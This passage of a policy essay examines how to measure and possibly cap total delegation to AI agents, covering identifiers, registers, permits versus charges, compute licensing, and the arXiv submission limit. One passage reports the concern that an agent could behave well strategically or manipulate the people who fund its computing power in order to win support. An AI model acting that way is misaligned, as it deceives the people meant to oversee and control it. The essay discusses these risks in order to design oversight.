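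| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that agents spend without approval | Probably banks and payment firms | Proposal |
| AI's share of major corporate decisions | Decisions made mainly by AI | Probably auditors or survey researchers | Proposal |
| Agent identifiers | Interactions that involve an agent | Developers, and the businesses agents deal with | Standards work at an early stage |
| Public registers | Registered systems or agents | Governments | EU rule for high-risk systems; draft in Estonia |
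| AI Agent Index | Prominent agent products | Academic researchers | Published |
| Incident reports | Serious failures | US state agencies | California's law in force; New York's and Illinois's due in 2027 |
| Business surveys | Firms that use AI | Statistical offices | Running |

The first three measures come from Kulveit and colleagues, who wanted to detect gradual disempowerment early. They come closest to what people worry about and are the hardest to define. When a law firm pays for an AI service, national accounts record the supplier's sales and divide its income between wages and profits. The accounts have no category for what the AI itself produced, so someone would have to decide how much of the law firm's fee to attribute to it.

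The share of corporate decisions made by AI is similarly hard to define. If AI recommends 100 mergers and a board approves all of them after a short discussion, the share could reasonably be 0% or 100%. Unsupervised spending by AI agents is easier to define, because a payment has an amount and a person either approved it or didn't. But banks could count it only if they knew which payments came from agents.

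Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much popular culture people still make themselves and how complicated laws become, since complicated laws are harder to follow without AI. They admit that they lack outside reference points, and they leave open the level at which human influence becomes critically weak. An indicator could therefore show a change long before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

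### Identifiers and registers

An agent identifier is a label that shows an AI agent is involved in an interaction. In the version Chan and colleagues describe, it could be a line of text attached to each request an agent sends to a website. The label could lead to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, what the agent may do, and who is responsible for it. Governments could then publish summary statistics on how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

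The difficulty is getting agents to carry the label. Banks could refuse requests that lack one, but an agent can also use the ordinary web page and behave like a human customer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) expects that businesses that deal only with agents will find it easier to demand identifiers than businesses that also serve people, and it warns that thieves could steal the identifiers. A count based on identifiers would probably be most complete for well-run firms and least complete for the people a regulator most wants to know about. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory through which agents could find and verify each other. A count based on that directory would have the same bias, because it would include only agents whose owners want others to find them.

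In the United States, the main official effort is at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST. Its concept paper from February, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks how existing security standards could give agents identities of their own, separate from their users'. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* from Identiverse. NIST staff published design principles in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The center has released a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments", and a draft project description is still to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's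 current term for AI.)

The project would cover agents inside organizations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That is a sensible start on security, since a company controls its own systems, but it puts off covering the agents that are hardest to count. The government has the same problem in its own offices. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that it had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

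The EU has gone further with its AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems in listed high-risk areas to register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. The database records that a system exists and who provides it, but not what it does once it is running, so a registered system might decide ten cases a year or ten million. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most AI agents probably fall outside the listed areas.

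Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft Estonian plan that would let a person enter an "agent code" in a shared register, so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The government first meant to include companies and allow several agents per person, but it has narrowed the plan to one agent per person and will review the results before going further. Experts warned that the scheme could create security risks and miss its goals. Even if it works, it would at first leave out companies, which may well account for most of the delegation.

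### Catalogues, incident reports and surveys

Academic researchers compile the AI Agent Index from public information and correspondence with developers. Its 2025 edition describes the capabilities and safety features of 30 prominent agents, among other details. This is useful for comparing products, but each agent gets an entry regardless of how many people use it, so the number of entries doesn't measure how much people delegate to AI.

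Incident reports count failures, not the total amount of delegation. From January 1, 2027, New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state's Department of Financial Services registers developers, not agents (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would at least put the reports in one place.

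A rise in reported incidents might mean more delegation, worse agents or more honest reporting. Incident reports are particularly poor at detecting dependence, because if agents worked smoothly, the number of reports could stay near zero while a country became unable to manage without them.

Business surveys cover firms regardless of which AI supplier they use. The US Census Bureau, for example, has asked companies about their use of AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since 2023. But a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot can give the same answer as a firm whose agents run its accounts. Statistical offices could fix much of this cheaply by also asking whether AI systems make payments, send messages or change records without a person approving each action. The answers would be rough, because managers don't always know, but they would be the nearest thing to a national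 figure for how widely firms let AI act on its own.

### What the labour share doesn't measure

One economic indicator that Kulveit and colleagues want to supplement is the labour share, the part of a country's income that pays for work, which has been measured for decades. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that the pay and benefits of US employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of that year. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues had put the US labour share at around 60% of GDP and described it as remarkably stable for over a century. Comparing the two figures could give the impression that workers lost ten points in less than two years because of AI.

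The figures aren't comparable, mainly because they count different people's work. The 49.6% covers only employees, while the 60% comes from an international dataset that also treats part of what self-employed people earn as pay for their work. Suppose an economy's income is 100, employees receive 50, and self-employed people earn 15, of which statisticians treat 10 as pay for work. The labour share is 50% by the first method and 60% by the second. The difference between gross domestic income and GDP explains little of the gap, because they are two ways of measuring the same economy.

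A real fall in the labour share wouldn't measure delegation either. The share falls whenever profits and rents grow faster than pay, which can happen because of rising prices, weak competition or a boom in an industry with few workers. It can also fall more where firms delegate less. If a firm dismissed nine of its ten clerks and had the last one read and approve every letter that AI drafts, its wage bill would fall by 90%, but it would have granted AI no autonomy. If a rival moved all ten clerks to other work and let agents answer the letters unreviewed, its wage bill wouldn't change.

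The labour share is more relevant to gradual disempowerment, because it roughly reflects how much the economy still pays people for being useful. It can still mislead, since very high pay for a few engineers could keep it from falling while most workers lost their bargaining power.

### Why driverless miles are easier to count

Driverless cars show that people can count delegation under the right conditions. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week and had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June. Waymo calculated that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

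Driverless miles are easy to count because a mile is a standard unit and a car either has a driver in it or doesn't. Waymo runs its whole fleet and records every trip, so nobody has to combine logs from several companies. Crashes are hard to hide because they leave evidence with police, insurers and injured people. Human drivers' crash rate per mile also provides a baseline for comparison, of the kind Kulveit and colleagues couldn't find for society at large.

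Waymo also needs the state's permission, which gives officials a reason and a right to ask questions. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, but not city streets, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Officials could narrow the permission because the kind of road is easy to define and the company knows which kind each car is on.

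Waymo's mileage is an incomplete measure. A mile on a freeway and a mile past a school carry different risks, Waymo made the safety comparison itself, and mileage doesn't show how many passengers would be stranded if the service stopped. But most AI agents don't have even a comparable unit, a known operator or a human baseline.

Some organizations could measure part of the total. A hospital could count the scans that AI reads with no doctor involved, a bank could count the loans that AI refuses, and a benefits agency could count the claims that AI decides. Each field has a natural unit to count, an organization that keeps records, and a regulator with some authority over it. Adding scans to loans would make no sense, so the result would be a set of partial totals. They would cover the decisions where mistakes hurt people most, but miss nearly everything that programmers and office workers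 delegate.

### Privacy and the temptation to game the figures

Detailed records of what agents do also show what their users do. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse these records for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their traffic passes through a few large companies. If cloud companies had to monitor their customers' agents, a handful of firms would be watching much of society.

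Measuring the total takes far less information than an investigation. Suppliers could report only summary statistics, with a little random noise added so that the figures revealed almost nothing about any one person. But rare behaviour would disappear from the data. Anthropic's study left out any group of actions that came from too few customers, which protects those customers but may hide the unusual and risky uses that a regulator would look for.

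Counting the same user across several suppliers requires more intrusive data, because somebody has to match the records. Chan and colleagues point to a precedent in US futures markets, where the regulator collects identifying details only from traders above a certain size, to add up their business across accounts and brokers. Under a similar rule for agents, small users wouldn't have to identify themselves. But most small grants of autonomy would fall below the threshold, so surveys and anonymous statistics would still have to cover them.

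Once a figure matters to a company's reputation or legal duties, the company has a reason to improve it by the easiest means. A firm that wants fewer unsupervised actions on its record can put 1,000 deletions into a single command, which counts as one tool call. A firm that wants a higher supervised share can add an approval button. If staff click it without reading, the share rises to 100% without making anyone safer. The extra prompts could even worsen the remaining supervision by adding to approval fatigue, which NIST also warns about.

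Good rules can remove some of these temptations. The EU requires providers to register a system in a listed area even if they conclude that it isn't high-risk, so a company can't stay out of the database just by assessing its own system favourably. Regulators could also measure supervision directly instead of counting approvals, as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands in among the permission prompts that its testers saw. A regulator could run the same test unannounced at a bank, using harmless errors, to find out how often staff notice what they are approving. The easiest way for the bank to improve that figure would be to make sure that a person or a reliable automated check caught the errors.

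## Could anyone cap the total?

Nobody could cap total delegation to AI today, because nobody can count it. Governments, professions and groups of firms could cap parts of it, mainly where one body already keeps the records. Whether they should depends on how much harm the total does and how easily people can get around the limit.

A cap would limit the total authority delegated to AI, whereas most rules about AI apply to each grant of authority separately. For example, a law might require an agent to ask a person before spending more than $100. Ten thousand agents could then spend $1 million together without asking anyone. Such a rule can make each grant safer and may discourage some people from delegating, but the total can still rise if the number of agents does.

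### What happened when arXiv limited submissions

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers post without waiting for a journal to review them. Volunteer moderators check what comes in. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to be a problem, and moderators used their own discretion to slow down those who did, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its new policy. Submissions then doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

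On October 1, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. It called the limit a stopgap. That month it received a record 42,152 papers, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of just under 3% over the previous two years. One month is little evidence, and submissions might have risen even faster without the limit, but there is no sign yet that it reduced the total.

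The limit applies to each submitter, so the total can still grow if more people submit. If 10,000 people send one paper each and 1,000 send five each, the total is 15,000. A limit of two papers per person cuts this to 12,000. But if 3,000 co-authors who used to leave submission to a colleague now send one paper each, the total is back at 15,000. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would do something like this, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who wrote it.

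arXiv may still get what it wanted. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up far too much of the moderators' time, so that good papers could wait days or weeks. A limit per person shares out that time more fairly even if the moderators have just as much to read. arXiv has other rules of the same type. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, and in May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-generated work.

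arXiv sees every submission, so unlike almost anyone dealing with AI agents, it could cap the sum. It could accept the first 30,000 papers each month and turn away the rest. But it would then reject sound papers because other people had been quicker, and authors would rush to submit on the first of the month. Avasthi (2026) objects even to the milder rule, under which rejected papers count toward a person's two. She complains that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, instead of how much science people are doing. October's figures suggest that it doesn't yet, though her complaint would be fair against a true cap.

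Neither version would cap the use of AI. Someone could have AI write two papers in a month and stay within arXiv's limit, but would break it by writing three without AI.

### Permits or charges?

A regulator who could count delegation would have two basic ways to limit it. They could issue a fixed number of permits, or charge for each grant and let people decide how many to make. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) analyses this choice for any activity that a central authority wants to control. If the regulator knows everyone's costs and benefits, the two methods are equivalent, because for any number of permits some charge normally leads to the same result, but they differ when the regulator is unsure of those costs and benefits.

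Permits work well for the 1,000 identical firms, which each gain 5 by letting agents act unreviewed and do best as a group when 250 of them delegate. If the regulator issues 250 permits, exactly 250 firms delegate. The regulator could auction the permits and raise about 1,250, since every firm would pay almost 5 for one. Sharing that equally gives each firm 1.25, which exceeds the 0.625 of harm each suffers, so all 1,000 are better off than with no delegation. Without the auction, the 750 firms with no permit would be worse off.

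A charge works badly for the same firms. At 4.90 all 1,000 delegate, because each still gains 0.10 after paying, which is more than the tiny harm it does to itself. At 5.10 none does. At 5, which equals the harm the 250th firm adds, every firm is almost indifferent, so the charge doesn't determine how many delegate. Weitzman argued that, in general, when the cost of complying hardly varies, even the smallest mistake in the price produces far too much or far too little of the activity.

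A charge can work when some firms gain more from delegating than others, as real firms do. If gains fall in even steps from about 15 for the first firm to 5 for the last, and the harm is the same as before, the best number of delegating firms is now 500. The regulator can reach it with 500 tradable permits or a charge of 10. A lottery for permits that can't be traded would waste much of the benefit, because the winners would gain 10 on average, while the 500 firms with the most to gain would average 12.5. Trading moves the permits to those 500 firms, and a charge leads the same firms to delegate.

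Now suppose that better AI makes delegation worth 3 more to every firm, and the regulator doesn't notice:

| | Firms that delegate | Combined gain after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best number | 600 | 5,400 |
| 500 permits | 500 | 5,250 |
| Charge of 10 | 800 | 4,800 |

Permits do better here because the harm grows quickly as more firms delegate, so overshooting does a lot of damage. If each delegating firm instead added a constant 10 to the total harm, the best number of delegating firms after the improvement would be 800. The charge of 10 would produce exactly that number, with a combined gain of 3,200, while 500 permits would limit the gain to 2,750. Under Weitzman's rule, a fixed quantity is better when the benefits of control curve more sharply than its costs, and a price is better otherwise.

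Kaplow and Shavell (2002) object that this comparison is unfair to the charge because it fixes the charge in advance. They argue that a charge that varies with the harm works better than a quota. In the example, a charge of one fiftieth of the number of delegating firms would be 10 with 500 firms and 12 with 600. After the improvement in AI, the number of delegating firms would stop at 600 without the regulator having to know that AI had improved. But the regulator would need an up-to-date count of delegating firms, which is as hard to get as the count needed to enforce permits.

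Different harms from delegation seem to call for different instruments. Permits clearly suit a cascade among agents, because a small error in setting a charge could be disastrous. In the example of ten firms whose failing agents take down others, two firms could widen their agents' permissions safely, but the third pushed the system past its critical point. A charge set slightly too low would let that third firm in. Dependence builds up over years, so a charge may suit it better. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that research on climate change strongly favours taxes over tradable permits for this kind of reason. Five or ten years of human carbon dioxide emissions are a tiny fraction of what has already built up, so missing the target in one period does little additional damage.

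Fisheries offer another argument for charges, though a weaker one for AI. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that when nobody knows how well fish stocks will recover, taxes are preferable to transferable quotas, because a tax can leave the desired number of fish in the sea and a quota can't guarantee that. The tax works because scarce fish cost more to catch, so boats stop earlier. With delegation, however, a firm has more reason to use AI as people who can do the job by hand become scarcer.

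*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* also shows that letting firms trade permits can be less efficient than fixing quantities if the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. A regulator might allow 1,000 unreviewed loan decisions and 1,000 unreviewed scan readings a day. If banks could buy the hospitals' permits, all 2,000 might go to loans, which could be far more than the regulator would have allowed for lending alone.

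Weitzman pointed out a case that neither permits nor charges fit. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Most delegation is similar, in that an inspector can't count the actions a firm's agents took without review last year but can check whether an automated reviewer runs before any irreversible action. Requiring that reviewer would be a rule for each grant, and may often be the best available substitute for a cap on the total.

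### A cap on air pollution

Since 1994, California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market has capped the nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides emitted by hundreds of facilities, and its results have been measured. Each facility gets free emission rights, fewer each year, so it must cut its emissions or buy rights from facilities that have cut theirs more than they needed to.

Officials designed the market to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by 70% between 1994 and 2003. Emissions fell at only a fraction of the expected rate, because the early caps were too generous. If a regulator issues 1,200 permits to 1,000 firms, every firm can have one and nothing changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that such markets need a great deal of planning beforehand and management for as long as they run.

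A cap on delegation would probably start out too generous as well, since the regulator would lack years of reliable records and firms would have an incentive to overstate their needs. Pollution was easier to cap in other ways. A tonne of nitrogen oxides from one plant is much like a tonne from another, whereas a thousand file edits and a thousand loan refusals have almost nothing in common. The plants were large, fixed and few. Owners could also meet the cap by installing cleaner equipment, without cutting production. A firm under a cap on unreviewed actions could only review more of them or do less with AI, unless the rules accepted automated review as a substitute.

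### Reserving decisions for people

The simplest cap on a total is zero. If a law forbids AI to decide parole, the limit is zero for each prison and for the whole country, so nobody has to add up decisions across prisons, and an inspector can prove a violation with one case. The public would support some such bans, judging by the Rutgers survey.

Most existing law is looser than this. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, and organisations that use the systems must assign that oversight to competent, trained staff. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision or limit how many decisions one person may oversee, so an agency could put one caseworker in charge of a thousand automated decisions a day, or perhaps a hundred thousand.

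Reserving a decision for a person also limits delegation less when that person only rubber-stamps what AI suggests. Reed and colleagues hold regulated firms responsible for countering this through training and internal procedures. They distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user gives to the agent. A manager might set the goal of finding 20 good candidates among 2,000 applicants, let an agent choose the 20, and then interview those 20. The manager makes the hiring decision, as the law requires, but AI has already rejected 1,980 people.

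Legislators could close part of this gap by limiting how much one person may sign. If a caseworker must spend at least ten minutes on each claim, they can sign at most 48 in an eight-hour day, and 100 caseworkers can sign 4,800. The number of caseworkers then limits the agency's output. The agency would lose most of the savings from AI, and the rule would still not guarantee that anyone used the ten minutes to think.

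Reserving decisions for humans is even harder between countries. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Killing is the decision people most want to reserve for humans, so agreement on less dramatic decisions will presumably be slower.

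### Limits set by developers

Developers could act fastest, because they can change a default in a day, but users who dislike the default can override it. A developer could also build in a hard limit, such as ten unreviewed payments per account per day. This would have the same weakness as arXiv's limit, since a firm could open more accounts, and it wouldn't limit the total number of accounts.

The leading developers might agree on a limit, which would affect a very large share of use. Each would then be tempted to offer customers slightly more freedom than the others, and competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. A developer acting alone would probably lose business, as Kulveit and colleagues expect of any firm that insists on strict human oversight. Developers are therefore better placed to make each act of delegation safer than to limit the total.

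### Metering computing power

An agent can't run without computing power, which people can measure and withhold. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a mechanism that lets the people an agent affects control how much computing power it gets.

In each period, people who want the agent to run contribute to one fund and people who want it stopped contribute to another. They pay in a special governance currency, which the agent itself can't hold. The mechanism measures each side's support by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum:

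S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

If five supporters of an agent give 4 each, their support is (√4 + √4 + √4 + √4 + √4)² = 100. A wealthy objector who gives 36 has a support of 36. The agent has more support because more people back it, even though the objector gave more money than the supporters' combined 20. This works only if nobody can pose as several people, which Chandra and colleagues assume some other system prevents.

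If the lead in support is large enough, the agent receives a licence for a certain amount of computing power. The chip can check the licence without outside help, and the licence expires at the end of the period. A bigger lead gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set and that no amount of support can raise. Starting an agent takes a bigger lead than keeping it going, so it doesn't switch on and off with every small change in opinion.

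Chandra and colleagues designed the mechanism for one agent at a time, with a limited community of affected people and reversible harm, and they exclude catastrophic harm. They doubt that commercial platforms would adopt it voluntarily, so they suggest that regulators require it for some agents, or that cooperatives and cities use it for agents that serve their own members. Operators that kept to the rules would have limited liability, to make the requirement easier to accept.

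The ceiling on computing power applies to each agent, so a thousand approved agents could use a thousand times as much as one. Each community might reasonably approve its own agent without anyone voting on the total, so the mechanism doesn't cap it. A government could limit total computing power by issuing all the licences from one pool, but computing power is a rough measure of delegation. A more efficient model could make ten times as many decisions under the same licence. People could also run agents on chips that don't check for licences.

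Chandra and colleagues consider manipulation by the agent itself the main open problem. People judge an agent partly by its past behaviour, so it could behave well to win support, or try to influence the people who fund it. A cap that relies on users' consent is least reliable when those users depend on the agent for information.

### Supervision on the financial model

Financial regulators already watch for risks that no single bank can see. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use to estimate loan losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan that would be lost and by the size of the loan. For an AI agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can reach. If an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year and would lose half of the $10 million it controls, the expected loss is $50,000.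 If a supervisor limited the agent's reach to $1 million, the expected loss would fall to $5,000.

For a hundred such agents, the expected loss is $5 million a year. But if they all run on one model and fail together, the banks lose $500 million in one year out of 100. Rules on each agent's reach can't stop failures from coinciding, so a supervisor would also need a limit on the whole system, such as allowing no more than a third of the banks' payment agents to run on any one model.

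This would cap shared dependence but not the total amount of delegation. Nagaraj and Lee think that structural limits like this have a lasting advantage over monitoring. If a supervisor makes it impossible for agents to take some catastrophic action, the protection remains however capable attackers become, whereas detection has to improve whenever attackers do.

Supervisors have the authority and the data to do this for banks. The limit would not cover lending or trading that moved to firms they don't supervise. It would also be less effective than it appears if the permitted models shared many of their mistakes, as models from different companies often do.

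### Agreements among the users of a shared resource

Among the communities Elinor Ostrom studied, the ones that lasted tended to know who was entitled to use the shared resource and to give members a say in the rules. Members, or people answerable to them, usually kept watch, and penalties usually started small and grew with repeated offences.

The ten hospitals in the earlier example could manage their reserve of skilled doctors in this way. The region needs at least three of them to keep five doctors each who can read scans unaided, so the hospitals could agree on which three and share the bill. If keeping up the skill costs each of the three $100,000 a year, each of the ten pays $30,000. They could test the 15 doctors once a year without AI. A hospital whose doctors failed the test might first get a warning, then a larger bill, and then lose its right to borrow doctors in an emergency.

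The agreement caps the number of hospitals that depend completely on AI without anyone having to count what the AI does. A minimum level of human skill is easier to check than a limit on AI use, and it protects the skill people would miss. The agreement is weaker if a hospital names doctors who practise only in the week before the test, or if hospitals outside the agreement expect to borrow the same 15 doctors.

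Trade associations and professions could copy the arrangement, because their members know one another. Programmers on opposite sides of the world who let their agents publish code have no such group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that an organisation has less control once its agents start dealing with strangers, and that no existing actor is responsible for some of the resulting risks.

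### The case against a cap

As AI improves, a cap matters more, but firms also gain more by evading it. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, deterring a firm that gains 5 by breaking the cap requires a fine of more than 50. If better AI raises the gain to 50, the fine has to exceed 500, and the firm will also spend more on hiding violations because it has more to lose. Firms can also try to change the rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments in favour of such replacement. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

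A limit can be useful even if some firms evade it. Tax evasion is common, but governments still collect most of what people owe. Banks and hospitals are likely to comply because they already keep records for other reasons and could lose their licences. But firms that evade the limit would gain an advantage over those that obey it, and honest firms might stop supporting it.

A cap wouldn't apply in countries that don't adopt it, and people could evade it by running openly released models on their own computers. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) models pollution that crosses borders when each jurisdiction acts strategically. In that model, each jurisdiction does best to choose between charges and permits by looking at its own costs and benefits. Countries therefore don't need to agree on which to use, but a country that counts only the harm to itself will set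 its limit too loosely for everyone else.

This objection is weaker for decisions about people than for ordinary production. A software firm can have its code written in another country, but a parole board can't move its prisoners there. A rule against automated parole decisions also applies whichever model the board has downloaded. California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways without asking other states to do the same. Countries would still feel pressure to relax rules that slowed their exporters, and the pressure would probably be strongest in defence.

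Whoever controls a cap also gains power. Officials could give permits to friendly firms, and a government might exempt its own police and tax offices, where people have some of the strongest reasons to worry about delegation. Giving existing companies free permits can also entrench them, since newcomers would have to buy theirs. For people who worry more about AI concentrating power than about everyone losing it, a central authority that decides who may use AI agents could be worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

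Rules about who decides can reduce this danger. A legislature could set the number in public and require an auction, so that officials had no favours to hand out. Weitzman noted that when an executive agency controls prices and the legislature controls quantities, the agency could respond more flexibly but might give in more easily to special interests. Agreements among users, like the one between the hospitals, need no central authority but cover much less.

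Anthropic advises against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It would have regulators ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Its evidence that people approve actions carelessly gives it a strong case, since a cap on "unsupervised" actions would push firms toward such approvals. The objection is much weaker against reserving a few important decisions for people, or against a cap that counts an action as supervised only if it goes through a check that has been shown to catch errors.

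The main drawback of a cap is that it can prevent useful delegation. This loss can be large, and the regulator may never see it. In the example of 1,000 identical firms with 250 permits, if the harm is as large as first assumed, the cap turns a combined loss of 5,000 into a gain of 625, an improvement of 5,625. If the harm is only a quarter as large, all 1,000 firms should delegate, for a combined gain of 2,500, and the cap cuts this to about 1,094, a reduction of about 1,406. A regulator who can't tell which case is real should impose the cap only if the chance of the larger harm is more than one in five.

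The one-in-five figure comes from invented numbers, but a real regulator would face the same kind of calculation. It could easily come out against a cap for most office work and programming, and in favour of one for a few decisions that are hard to undo. The regulator could also start with a loose cap and tighten it as evidence arrived. That would cost little at first and would force firms to start keeping records. But firms would have years to become dependent on AI before the cap had any effect, and by then tightening it might be too expensive.
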